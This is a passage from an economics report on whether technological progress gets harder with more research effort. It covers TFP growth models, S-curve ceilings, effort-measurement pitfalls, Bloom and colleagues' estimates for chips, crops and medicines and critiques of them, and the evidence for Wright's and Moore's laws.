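One objection to the additive model is that TFP follows a straight line only between breaks. The yearly increase in American TFP jumped around 1930, and Philippon finds earlier breaks in British growth in the late seventeenth century and around 1830. Over several centuries, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look a lot like an exponential. The additive model may therefore forecast the next twenty years well but the next two hundred poorly, since it can't predict the next break.

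The result also depends on how economists define TFP. They can treat technology as multiplying all of output, like A in the formula, or only labour, in which case it equals A raised to the power 1/(1−α), or about 1.43. If A goes from 1 to 2 to 3, the labour version accelerates, going from 1 to 2.7 to 4.8. Philippon found that the output version was roughly linear if he counted better education as part of technology, and that the labour version was roughly linear if he didn't. He saw no clear statistical reason to prefer one to the other.

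A third problem is that errors in price indexes carry over into TFP. Suppose official statistics understate the growth of American output by one percentage point a year because they miss improvements in quality, and everything else in the calculation is correct. True TFP growth would then have fallen from about 3.5% a year in 1947 to 1.9% in 2019, but the yearly increase in its level would have tripled, so neither model would describe the data well.

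Philippon gives a reason to expect additive growth in most industries. A microscope may help researchers find a new drug, which makes patients healthier, but the chain usually stops there. For exponential growth, the drug would have to help someone build a better microscope. He thinks computer chips may come close to this, but that it is very hard to imagine in services without a revolution in AI.

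None of this shows whether research has logarithmic returns, because TFP is measured here against time rather than research effort. If effort grew exponentially over the same years, the level of TFP rose with the logarithm of effort, but the number of times TFP doubled rose more slowly than that. Economists also disagree about whether to divide percentage growth by the number of researchers. Callum Jones and colleagues avoid the question by leaving effort out, partly because formal research spending covers only a fraction of innovative activity and is usually unrecorded before the Second World War.

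### Why a short series can't reveal a ceiling

Philippon's two models were indistinguishable in the data for 1947 to 1983. This is a common problem, because most smooth curves look alike over a short stretch. Callum Jones and colleagues estimate how long one would have to wait to tell linear from exponential growth. If both start at 1 and grow at an initial rate g, then after t years they differ by:

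e^(gt) − 1 − gt ≈ (gt)²/2

With growth of 2% a year and random measurement errors of about 1%, the gap takes roughly ten years to reach twice the size of a typical error. With errors of 5%, it takes about 21 years. Both estimates assume that the analyst already knows the initial growth rate, which is rarely true.

A ceiling is even harder to detect. Technologies often follow an S-curve, which starts out nearly exponential, passes an inflection point and then levels off. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the inflection point comes halfway to the ceiling. If E is the value of a pure exponential that starts at 1, a logistic curve that also starts at 1, with the same growth parameter and a ceiling of C, has the value:

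S = C × E / (C + E − 1)

The initial growth rates then differ by only 1% when the ceiling is 100 and by 0.1% when it is 1,000. The table compares the three curves at the same times.

| Pure exponential | S-curve with ceiling 1,000 | S-curve with ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 4.98 | 4.81 |
| 10 | 9.91 | 9.17 |
| 50 | 47.7 | 33.6 |
| 100 | 91.0 | 50.3 |

When the exponential has reached 5, the two S-curves are less than 4% apart, although one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. The analyst must also estimate the growth rate, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. If the exponential's growth rate is reduced by 2.4% (from 10% a year to 9.76%, for example), it stays within 1% of the S-curve with a ceiling of 100 until the original exponential reaches 5. Very few histories of technology are accurate enough to show the difference.

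By the time the exponential reaches 50, the S-curve with a ceiling of 100 has fallen a third below it, and an analyst would probably notice. The S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is only 5% below. So a ceiling tends to become visible in the data only after the technology has covered much of the distance to it. Until then, the data can rule out low ceilings, since a technology that has reached 33 can't have a limit of 20, but they provide little information about high ones. Physics or chemistry may provide a better estimate of the limit than any fitted curve.

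The shape of progress also depends on whether the curve covers one technology or many. The Roots of Progress points out that each technology tends to follow an S-curve, but that many of them added together can produce exponential growth. Candles, gas lamps and electric bulbs each improved and then reached their limits, while the price of light kept falling. A forecaster who studied only gas lamps could have predicted their limit correctly but wrongly concluded that lighting would stop improving. Some measures also have a maximum. A test score can't exceed 100% even if the ability behind it keeps improving, which complicates the use of AI benchmarks to measure progress.

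### Errors in measuring effort

Errors in measuring effort can change the shape of a return curve just as much. A common one is to confuse annual with cumulative effort. If effort has grown at the same percentage rate for a long time, the two rise together and the mistake matters little. But suppose a field has received one unit of effort a year for thirty years and its budget then doubles. Annual effort doubles at once, while cumulative effort takes another fifteen years to go from 30 to 60. If returns are logarithmic in cumulative effort, the first year of the larger budget brings only about 9% of the gain from doubling cumulative effort. Someone who compared progress with the annual budget might conclude that the extra money had been wasted.

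Cumulative effort is also a problematic measure because the total depends on when the records begin. Suppose a field has already used 100 units of effort when records start, and then receives one unit a year. If returns are logarithmic, with one gain per doubling of total effort, the field makes 0.14 of a gain in the first 10 years, 0.26 in the first 20 and 0.49 in the first 40. An analyst who counts only recorded effort sees progress almost double each time effort doubles, and concludes that returns hardly diminish.

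Progress may also lag far behind the effort that produced it. Bresnahan and Gordon cite the economist Walter Oi's work on fifty inventions, fifteen of which took more than twenty years to get from the laboratory to the market. If research effort is growing, comparing this year's products with this year's spending makes research look less productive than it is, because much of the spending will produce results only later.

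When analysts measure effort in money, they have to adjust it for inflation, and the result depends on the price index. If research spending grows by 7% a year while general prices rise by 3% and researchers' wages by 5%, then over forty years real spending rises 4.6-fold when adjusted for general prices, but only 2.1-fold when adjusted for wages. Annual effort therefore doubles 2.2 times by the general index and 1.1 times by the wage index, so the same technological progress seems to require twice as many doublings by the general index. The wage index is better for estimating how many researchers the money could hire, and the general index for estimating what society gave up to pay them. Neither properly accounts for equipment. A laboratory that spends the same amount on computers every year gets far more computing power over time, so a price index that omits this improvement will understate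 the growth of its effort.

The choice of technologies can bias the results too. Long records exist mainly for technologies that people kept buying, usually because those technologies kept improving. Suppose that 50 new technologies improve by 10% a year and another 50 by 2%, and that after ten years buyers have abandoned 45 of the slow ones. A historian who collects data on the 55 survivors will find an average improvement of 9.3% a year, although the average for all 100 was 6%. The historian will also find too few early plateaus, because a technology that stalled after five years never produced a long enough record to study.

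Leaving out failed projects can also hide diminishing returns. Oi argued that unsuccessful inventions differ from dry holes in oil exploration because unsuccessful inventions leave no final product to absorb their costs. If every attempt at a new drug costs the same but the success rate falls from one in five to one in twenty, the cost per successful drug, including failures, quadruples. A study that counts only the money spent on successful drugs would find no change in cost.

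### Checks before accepting a curve

Most of these problems are easy to look for. A reader who comes across a claim that some technology progresses exponentially or logarithmically can ask:

- Does the horizontal axis show time, annual effort or cumulative effort? If it shows time, what happened to effort over the same years?
- Would a step near the top of the chart matter as much to users as an equal step near the bottom?
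- Does the curve keep its shape in another sensible unit, such as cost per lumen-hour instead of price per lamp?
- Did the analyst follow a single product or the service it provides, and do the data include the product's early years?
- Did the curve predict data that the analyst had not used to fit it, and did it do better than a straight line, a power law and an S-curve?
- At the end of the series, is the gap between the rival curves larger than the likely measurement error?
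- If effort is in money, which price index did the analyst use, and does the conclusion survive a different one?
- Who chose the technologies, and did they include the ones that failed?

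## Research effort and its results in chips, crops and medicines

The best-known test of whether progress gets harder compares the research effort put into a technology with the progress that resulted. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) made this comparison for computer chips, crops, medicines, American companies and the US economy as a whole. (Jones is Charles Jones, whose models of population and recipes appear above.) In almost every case, effort had grown several-fold while progress had kept the same pace or slowed. The final version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) has the same title and main result. Doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

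### Measuring output and effort

Research productivity is a technology's percentage growth in a year divided by that year's research effort. If 1,000 researchers raise the yield of a crop by 2% a year, and a generation later the same 2% takes 4,000, research productivity has fallen by three-quarters. Many theories of economic growth assume that research productivity stays constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing by the same percentage forever. The four economists tested that assumption.

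For most of their cases, they measured research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of university graduates, which gives an equivalent number of researchers. An advantage of this measure is that less able researchers count for less, because they earn less.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" looks at single technologies because figures for a whole economy can mislead. If the number of researchers doubles but so does the number of products they work on, each product has as many researchers as before and may improve just as fast, yet growth per researcher across the economy appears to halve.

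The table shows the working paper's estimates. The half-life is the time research productivity takes to halve, and β is the difficulty exponent. Ranges come from using a broader and a narrower definition of effort.

| Technology | Period | Effort multiplied by | Research productivity, change per year | Half-life (years) | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
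| Corn | 1969–2009 | 5 to 23 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 7 to 11 | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 7 to 23 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 9 to 16 | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 1.7 to 11 | +1.3% to −3.4% | 21, or rising | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 2 to 6 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 11 to 21 | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9 | −3.5% | 20 | none given |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 3.5 to 14 | −0.6% to −5.1% | 14 to 116 | none given |
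| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 6 to 16 | −6.8% to −10.1% | 7 to 10 | none given |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5 to 24 | −3.7% to −7.2% | 10 to 19 | none given |
| Listed companies, by sales | Three decades | 4 | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |

(The working paper puts the steeper decline for all cancers at 5.1% a year in one table and 5.7% in another. Only the first matches the 4.8-fold fall that it reports. There is a similar mismatch for breast cancer.)

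### Chips

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, or 35% a year with continuous compounding. Bloom and colleagues treated this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014 instead of measuring it year by year, so in their estimate research productivity falls by the same factor that research effort rises. If chips improved more slowly towards the end of the period, productivity fell further than they estimated.

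The estimate of research effort on chips uses the spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment from around the world. Deciding which research to count was difficult because many of these companies also do other things. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, and by 2010 only 8% were. Weighting each company's spending by its share of semiconductor patents reduces the estimated rise in effort to a factor of 8, while another reasonable method increases it to a factor of 26.

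Intel's own research effort rose by a factor of 347, but the company accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so most of that increase reflects its growth from a small company into a large one. The choice of companies can therefore badly distort the result. Records that missed other small companies of the 1970s would cause a milder form of the same error. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this by including firms that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild.

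### Crops

Average American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Crops suit this kind of study because an ear of corn today is much the same product as one from fifty years ago, as the economist Matt Clancy points out in What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. In his example of where the gains came from, a corn plant in Iowa yielded about as much in 2020 as in 1963, but farmers grew more than twice as many plants on each acre.

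The narrower definition of effort covers breeding and genetic engineering, and the broader one adds research on pests, weeds and disease. Dividing the change in effort by the change in research productivity gives the change in yield growth. By that calculation, over the forty years the percentage growth rate of yields fell by more than half for corn and by almost half for wheat, rose slightly for soybeans, and nearly tripled for cotton.

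Cotton is the clearest exception in the study. Under the broader definition, research effort on cotton rose by only 1.3% a year, which is close to flat, so its progress should have slowed if the claim were right. Instead, it accelerated. Effort on wheat grew almost as slowly (1.7% a year), and wheat's progress did slow over the period as a whole. But Clancy notes that both crops had long periods when roughly constant effort sustained constant growth in yields. Farm yields also depend on weather, pests and how much farmers spend per acre, so cotton's acceleration may owe little to research. Even so, the claim fits only three of the four crops, so it should not be treated as a law.

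### Medicines

Scannell and colleagues (2012) estimated in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, a reference to Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

Bloom and colleagues found a slower average decline, with a half-life of 20 years, but research productivity did not fall throughout the period. By 2007, it had fallen to one-eleventh of its 1970 level, halving about every 11 years. It then more than doubled, reaching one-fifth of its 1970 level by 2014. Much of the remaining difference between the two studies may arise because Bloom and colleagues adjusted spending for wages instead of general prices.

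There are three common explanations for the long decline, and they have different implications:

- Regulators may demand larger and longer trials than they used to. The cost of an approved drug then rises even if promising compounds are as easy to find as ever, and a change in the rules could bring it down again.
- New drugs have to compete with the old ones, many of which are now cheap. This is the record-breaking process from the model of random search, where each success makes the next one harder. The bar is much lower for diseases that have no good treatment, so output per dollar should recover when companies turn to those.
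- The easy biological targets may be used up. On its own, this explanation is difficult to square with the recovery after 2007, although new biology could have revealed a fresh set of targets.

Seven good years are not much evidence for any of them, because drug approvals vary a lot from year to year, and 2014 and 2015 were two of the best years on record.

Counting drugs also treats a cure and a minor variation as equal, and only two or three of the drugs approved in a typical year become commercial successes. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at deaths as well. The gain in life expectancy from progress against a disease is approximately the share of deaths it causes, multiplied by the years of life lost per death and the percentage fall in its death rate. If a disease causes 20% of deaths, shortens each victim's life by 10 years and has a 5% fall in its death rate, the average person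 gains 0.1 years, or 100 years of life per 1,000 people. For all cancers, the gain peaked at slightly more than 100 years per 1,000 people around 1990 and had dropped to about 60 in the 2000s.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured research effort on each disease by counting either all scientific publications about it or only those that reported clinical trials. Between 1975 and 2006, research productivity for all cancers fell by a factor of 1.2 when measured by all publications and 4.8 when measured by trials. For breast cancer, both measures show a large fall, 8-fold by publications and 23-fold by trials. Neither is a very good measure of effort, because the amount of work behind a paper varies and scientists may have become more inclined to publish.

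For both cancer categories, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. That fits Cotton-Barratt's expectation that returns are better than logarithmic when a field is new.

### Companies and the whole economy

Three handpicked areas may not be typical, so Bloom and colleagues also studied American companies listed on the stock market. They used growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per worker as rough measures of innovation. Average research productivity fell by 4% to 15% a year, depending on the measure, but results varied widely between companies. Of the 1,712 companies they could follow across two decades, 22% had rising research productivity when measured by sales growth.

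I would put the least weight on these results, as a company's sales can slow for many reasons besides a shortage of ideas.

Clancy similarly writes that the company data would not be very convincing without the case studies. He also reports that Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated the exercise for Germany and China and found that research productivity fell in both, much more steeply in China. Evidence from Japanese manufacturing shows research productivity rising in some industries and falling in others.

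For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Rising effort accounts for a factor of 23 in that fall, and slower growth in total factor productivity for the remaining factor of less than two. At this rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to maintain its growth rate.

The aggregate figures show a decline across the whole economy, so new product lines have not been enough to keep research as productive as ever. The case studies alone could not show this, because they follow existing technologies and could miss the new ones that replace them. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research into entirely new kinds of product could still be as productive as ever if all of the growth in effort had gone into improving existing ones, though they think this unlikely.

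What's New Under the Sun reviews this evidence and several related studies and concludes that innovation tends to get harder, though exceptions can last for decades.

### What flat effort implies

The difficulty exponent β comes from a simplified version of the growth equation given earlier, with research effort S in place of population:

growth rate of A = α S A^(−β)

The growth rate of a technology can be written as α A^(−β) S, where A is the level of the technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by S, or α A^(−β), so it falls by β% for each 1% improvement in the technology. Chips improved by 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7% a year, so β = 7/35 = 0.2. In the economy as a whole, total factor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year and research productivity fell by about 5% a year, so β is more than 3.

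To see what the equation implies for a given path of effort, write the growth rate as (dA/dt)/A and multiply both sides by A^β. The left side becomes A^(β−1) × dA/dt, which is the rate of change of A^β/β. Adding up over time gives, for β greater than zero:

A^β = A₀^β + αβR

A₀ is the starting level and R is the total effort since then. A depends only on this total, not on when the effort was made. Once R is large, A is proportional to R^(1/β), so each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies A by 2^(1/β). This is the law of logarithmic returns with progress measured in doublings, and the constant a from the opening formula is 1/β.

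With flat effort, R = St, and the equation becomes:

number of doublings of A = (1/β) log₂(1 + βg₀t)

Here g₀ is the initial growth rate. In the long run, A grows as time to the power 1/β, so the number of doublings grows as the logarithm of time. Low innovation pressure gives logarithmic progress in this sense. If effort instead grows at a constant rate n, the technology settles into exponential growth at the rate n/β, because research productivity then falls as fast as effort rises.

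Suppose the chip industry had frozen its research effort in 1971. With β = 0.2 and initial growth of 35% a year, the number of transistors on a chip would have doubled about 10 times by 2014 instead of almost 22 times. It would have increased about a thousandfold instead of three-million-fold, and by 2014 it would have been growing by only 9% a year.

When research effort has been growing at a rate n and a technology has been improving steadily at n/β, the technology's growth rate halves within 1/n years if effort stops growing and stays constant. That is about 15 years for chips, where effort grew by nearly 7% a year, and 23 years for the US economy, where it grew by 4.3%. The exponent β does not affect this delay, but it determines how much progress each doubling of cumulative effort brings. A doubling improves chips 32-fold, raises the US economy's total factor productivity by 23%, and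 raises corn yields by only 10 to 17%.

So the technology whose research productivity fell fast enough to make headlines has by far the mildest diminishing returns in the table, leaving aside the cotton estimate below zero. Bloom and colleagues explain this by demand. Computers are useful in so many industries that it paid to keep expanding chip research even as each researcher achieved less. In this report's terms, innovation pressure was high, and it pushed chips a long way along a fairly gentle curve. (They also say that effort grew faster in chips than anywhere else in the economy, but by their own narrower measure it grew faster still in corn and soybeans.)

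These calculations rely on the study's untested assumption that β stays constant as a technology improves. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object that one can always match the data by choosing a different β for each sector and period. A single ratio for each technology is enough to calculate the β that the equation would need, but not to test whether the equation is right.

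### Is percentage growth the right unit?

Many critics have asked why Bloom and colleagues divide a percentage by a number of people. Scott Alexander, the writer of Slate Star Codex, argued that one could just as well compare transistors with researchers, or percentage growth in one with percentage growth in the other, and find no change in productivity. The second comparison does give a constant ratio, because transistor counts grew about five times as fast as the number of researchers throughout the period. That ratio is 1/β, so Alexander's alternative and the falling research productivity describe the same curve.

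Alexander heard people raise this objection with Michael Webb at a conference, and Webb replied that a discovery in chipmaking usually brings a percentage improvement. A material that makes transistors 5% smaller in one dimension lets a manufacturer fit about 5% more of them on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. This is a good argument for chips, but it isn't obvious that a new wheat variety or cancer drug works the same way.

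Whether research productivity appears to rise or fall can depend on how ideas are counted. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculated in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that chips gained transistors about 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity therefore rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage.

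The unit matters less for crops, because returns to research diminished even when yield growth is measured in absolute amounts, though less steeply than in percentages. Guzey and colleagues point out that yields in all four crops grew by roughly constant amounts, as in Philippon's additive model, and not by constant percentages. If corn gained the same number of bushels per acre each year while research effort rose between 5-fold and 23-fold, the gain per researcher fell by those same factors.

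Guzey and colleagues also call the study inconsistent because it measures chips and crops in percentages but life expectancy in years. The study's reason is that life expectancy has historically risen in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues argue that if economists choose whichever unit makes past progress look steady, output per year is constant by construction, and research productivity can only reflect the number of researchers. This is a fair criticism of the claim that "ideas" in general are getting harder to find. It is a weaker objection to the narrower finding that maintaining the accustomed pace of progress takes more and more effort. Guzey and colleagues accept that this is reasonable to study, and Clancy thinks it is what most people care about.

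Some critics doubt that anyone should have expected constant research productivity. According to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s after 25 doublings, so it should be no surprise that the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers. Alexander makes the same point about the whole economy. If growth had kept up with the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be about 50% a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned $50 million in 2018. He considers constant progress from exponentially growing effort normal, which is an argument for diminishing returns.

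Economists had a reason to expect the opposite, similar to the earlier case for measuring growth in percentages. As a country gets richer, the same number of researchers has better equipment, so the improvements they make can grow in proportion to the economy. Clancy uses this argument to answer the objection that progress might be linear, but it applies less well to a single crop than to a whole economy.

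Another worry is that research has changed its goals. A gene that protects corn from insects may save farmers money on pesticide without raising yields much, and chip designers now care about energy use as well as density. What's New Under the Sun accepts this but doubts that the change is large enough to explain the fall in research productivity. For productivity to have stayed constant, the share of corn research aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95%, and the share of chip research aimed at density from 100% to about 5%.

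### Weaker researchers or weaker growth

As with Rescher's evidence, part of the measured decline could come from less able people joining a growing field. Dividing spending by wages partly corrects for this if pay reflects ability. Bloom and colleagues add that research productivity would still have fallen even if they halved the growth rate of effort, which they regard as an extreme adjustment. Effort in chips would then have risen about fourfold instead of 18-fold.

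According to Fort and colleagues, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) found that this kind of selection lowers average research productivity only temporarily, while the share of workers in research is growing. A field that stopped expanding under low pressure would therefore also stop diluting its talent. If half of the growth in chip research was dilution, the true β is about 0.1, and after a freeze in effort the growth rate would take around 30 years to halve instead of 15. Progress would still become logarithmic, but more slowly than the table implies.

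Fort and colleagues question whether ideas have become harder to find at all. Using confidential census data on American companies from 1977 to 2021, they examined separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. Overall, they found the familiar pattern of research spending rising threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per dollar of research rose, as did patents that other companies cited and those that introduced something new and influential.

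The results differ from earlier work partly because economists usually study listed companies, whose share of patents fell from 63% to 55%. Patents per dollar did fall at these companies, although quality-adjusted counts rose even there.

Fort and colleagues also estimated how a given company's patenting changes as its research spending rises. In the late 1970s, a 1% increase in spending was associated with 0.26% more patents, and by 2016 with 0.48% more. At those rates, a company that doubled its spending would have had about 20% more patents in the earlier period and 39% more in the later one. Returns within a company therefore still diminish, but less than they used to. The paper acknowledges that these are correlations, and companies that expand their research may differ in other ways.

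Companies whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was at least as strong in recent years as in earlier ones. But the growth not explained by companies' own patents and other characteristics declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may now gain less from one another's ideas, and list regulation and market structure among other forces that can affect growth. Bloom and colleagues had mentioned that established companies might be spending more on research that protects their market position.

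Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, as the dispute between the models of Kortum and Jones showed. Many important ideas are never patented, and Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas could be more important for growth and harder to find. Their results still seriously challenge the estimates for companies and for the whole economy, where much can happen between a discovery and a rise in output. The results have less bearing on the estimates for chips and corn, because transistors per chip and bushels per acre measure the technology itself.

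## Falling costs and cumulative production

Few industries have records of research effort as long as those for chips or corn, but many have kept count of what they made and what it cost. In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright studied the cost of building aircraft. His work gave its name to Wright's law, also called the experience curve, in which the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles:

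c = c₁ y^(−α)

Here y is cumulative production, c is the cost of a unit, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and α measures how steeply cost falls. Doubling y multiplies the cost by 2^(−α). McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 0.8 as a typical value for this factor, or an α of about 0.32. At that rate, the 200th unit costs 80% as much as the 100th.

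The usual explanation for Wright's law is learning by doing. Workers and engineers find better methods as they make a product, so cumulative production is a proxy for effort. If that is right, Wright's law is the law of logarithmic returns, with progress measured in halvings of cost. On a typical curve, each halving takes about 8.6 times as much cumulative production as the one before.

Suppose a factory has made one year's output at a cost of 100 per unit, and unit cost falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles. If the factory keeps making the same amount every year, cumulative output doubles after 1, 3, 7 and 15 more years, and unit cost falls to 80, 64, 51 and 41. If cumulative output instead doubles every two years, it doubles 7.5 times in those fifteen years, and unit cost falls to about 19. At the end of the period, unit cost is falling by about 2% a year with flat production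 and by 10.6% a year with growing production.

### Why Wright's law and Moore's law look alike

Gordon Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors on a chip. In the general form mentioned earlier, cost falls exponentially with time, whatever people do:

c = c₀ e^(−μt)

If cumulative production grows exponentially, so that y = y₀ e^(rt), substituting it into Wright's law gives a cost proportional to e^(−αrt). This is Moore's law with μ = αr. For example, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that cumulative production of solar modules grew by 31.8% a year over four decades, with an α of 0.38. Multiplying the two gives a fall in cost of 12.1% a year, which is also what they measured directly. (These rates, and the other improvement rates in this section, use continuous compounding unless a source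 gives only a plain percentage.)

Annual production is often erratic, but cumulative production is smoother. In the same data, the growth rate of annual aluminium production had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, compared with only 4 for cumulative production. A recession or boom that would help to distinguish between the two laws therefore hardly shows in cumulative production.

The laws' predictions still differ if the growth rate of production changes. Nagy and colleagues give the example of solar production suddenly growing faster. Wright's law predicts that costs would then fall faster, while Moore's law predicts that they would keep falling at the same rate. Testing these predictions requires technologies whose production did not grow exponentially, and Nagy and colleagues' database contained too few of them.

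Even a perfect experience curve would not show that production lowers cost, because lower prices also increase sales. Suppose outside inventions cut the cost of a product by 10% a year, and buyers purchase 2% more for every 1% fall in price. Production then grows by about 20% a year, and cost falls by 29% with each doubling of cumulative production, even though none of the savings came from experience making the product. Military orders during a war offer a better test of whether production lowers cost, since they don't depend much on price.

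### The large comparisons

Nagy and colleagues tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They used hindcasting, which means they fitted each law to the data up to some past year and compared its forecasts with the actual later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A law based on annual production, which would reflect economies of scale instead of accumulated learning, did worse over short periods. A combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the team left it out of the final ranking.

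The square root of the forecast error, with the error measured in logarithms, grew by about 2.5 percentage points with each additional year ahead. For household solar electricity, the forecast from data up to 2009 was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error therefore grows from a factor of two either way after eleven years to a factor of about five after twenty-one.

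Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested Moore's law alone. They started with 66 technologies, dropped 13 that had not improved by a statistically significant amount, and made 6,391 forecasts for the other 53. Each forecast used only six years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead. Their model treats cost as a steady trend plus random shocks that never wear off. In its simplest version, the typical error is proportional to:

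√(τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. With six years of data, m is 5, and a 20-year forecast has about nine times the typical error of a one-year forecast. The real errors grew with τ roughly as the model predicted, but they were larger than this version predicts because one year's shock tended to carry over into the next. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes. Their central forecast for the 2030 price was about 18% of the 2013 price, with a 5% chance that the price would not fall at all.

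The technologies' improvement rates ranged from 1% a year for carbon black, a pigment, to 84% for DNA sequencing. None outside sequencing and computer hardware exceeded 12%. There was some evidence that progress was slower than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead. Diminishing returns would cause such a shortfall, but few of the records were long enough to test this.

Most of the data in these two studies came from the same collection at the Santa Fe Institute, so the studies are less independent than they look. The records for many of the chemicals in that collection come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end before the oil crises of the 1970s and mostly describe industries that were expanding. The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, gasoline, corn and nuclear electricity. Their results are good evidence that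 technologies which improve tend to do so exponentially, but not that most technologies improve.

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, studied 28 technology domains and used broader measures of performance, such as an electric motor's power per kilogram. They tested how well an exponential fitted past data, not how well it forecast, so they report no errors comparable with those above. In all 28 domains, time explained more than 70% of the variation in the logarithm of performance (an r² above 0.7). Performance improved by 3.1% to 65% a year, depending on the domain, according to *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018).

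Fast progress is unusual even among patented technologies. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patents to estimate yearly improvement rates for 1,757 domains. ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, reports that more than 60% of them improved by less than 12.5% a year. The estimates range from 1.9% for mechanical skin treatments to 288.8% for some network software, but they come from a statistical model rather than measured performance.

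### Did effort grow too?

Measured progress is usually exponential in time. These comparisons are the strongest evidence for that, but they provide much less evidence about returns to effort. Farmer and Lafond used only cost data. Nagy and colleagues recorded production but not research, and cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Wright's law predicts exponential progress when cumulative production grows exponentially, so their results are compatible with logarithmic returns when progress is measured in halvings of cost.

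Only Magee and colleagues recorded something closer to research effort, the number of patents in each domain. For integrated circuits, they also had production and revenue. In 9 of the 28 domains, a power law in patents explained less than half of the variation in performance. In the working-paper version, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) report that performance followed Moore's law even where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. If patents measure effort, those domains kept improving exponentially under low innovation pressure, which contradicts the claim that progress is then logarithmic.

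There are two reasons for caution. The patents in a domain leave out useful work done elsewhere, so motor makers who file few patents may still benefit from other people's research on magnets. An r² threshold of 0.7 is also too low to rule out a slowdown. In the factory with flat production, cost fell to 41 over fifteen years at an ever slower pace, yet an exponential fitted to that path has an r² of 0.88. With a longer record, r² would fall toward 0.75 but never below it. Some of the real fits are much closer, such as 0.97 for transistors per microprocessor.

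That figure comes from *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017). Woo and Magee looked for a slowdown more directly by comparing each product's rate of improvement up to the point when 10% of potential buyers owned it with its rate up to the point when 50% did. Of 18 products, 10 had a lower rate over the longer period and 8 had a higher one, which is not a significant difference. But the longer period includes the shorter one, so the comparison understates any change. Ownership also grew faster between 30% and 50% (an average of 5.4 percentage points a year) than between 10% and 30% (3.8 points). The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when demand stops growing.

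Lafond and colleagues' data on 51 products show that production and progress can be only loosely related. The last column of the table uses their estimates of α, which are based on year-to-year changes, so it can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns.

| Product | Growth of cumulative production per year | Fall in cost per year | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 58% | 50% | 44% |
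| Solar modules | 32% | 12% | 23% |
| Ethylene | 11% | 6% | 31% |
| Primary aluminium | 9% | 2% | 13% |
| Wind turbines | 36% | 4% | 5% |
| Milk | 0.7% | 2% | 83% |

Cumulative production of wind turbines grew slightly faster than that of solar modules, but their cost fell only a third as fast. The data for milk track a measure of performance instead of cost. It improved by 2% a year for 78 years, while cumulative production grew so slowly that it would take a century to double. If production caused the improvement, another century of milking would cut the cost by 83%, which is hard to believe. Breeding, feed and machinery probably improved for other reasons. An industry with a stagnant market can therefore still be under high innovation pressure if someone keeps expanding the research.

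Lafond and colleagues also cite Funk and Magee (2015), who found large improvements in technologies that had hardly entered production. Magee and colleagues suggest in their working paper that Moore's law better describes long-run progress across many designs, while the experience curve may suit a single design made in one factory.

### Deriving the curve from logarithmic returns

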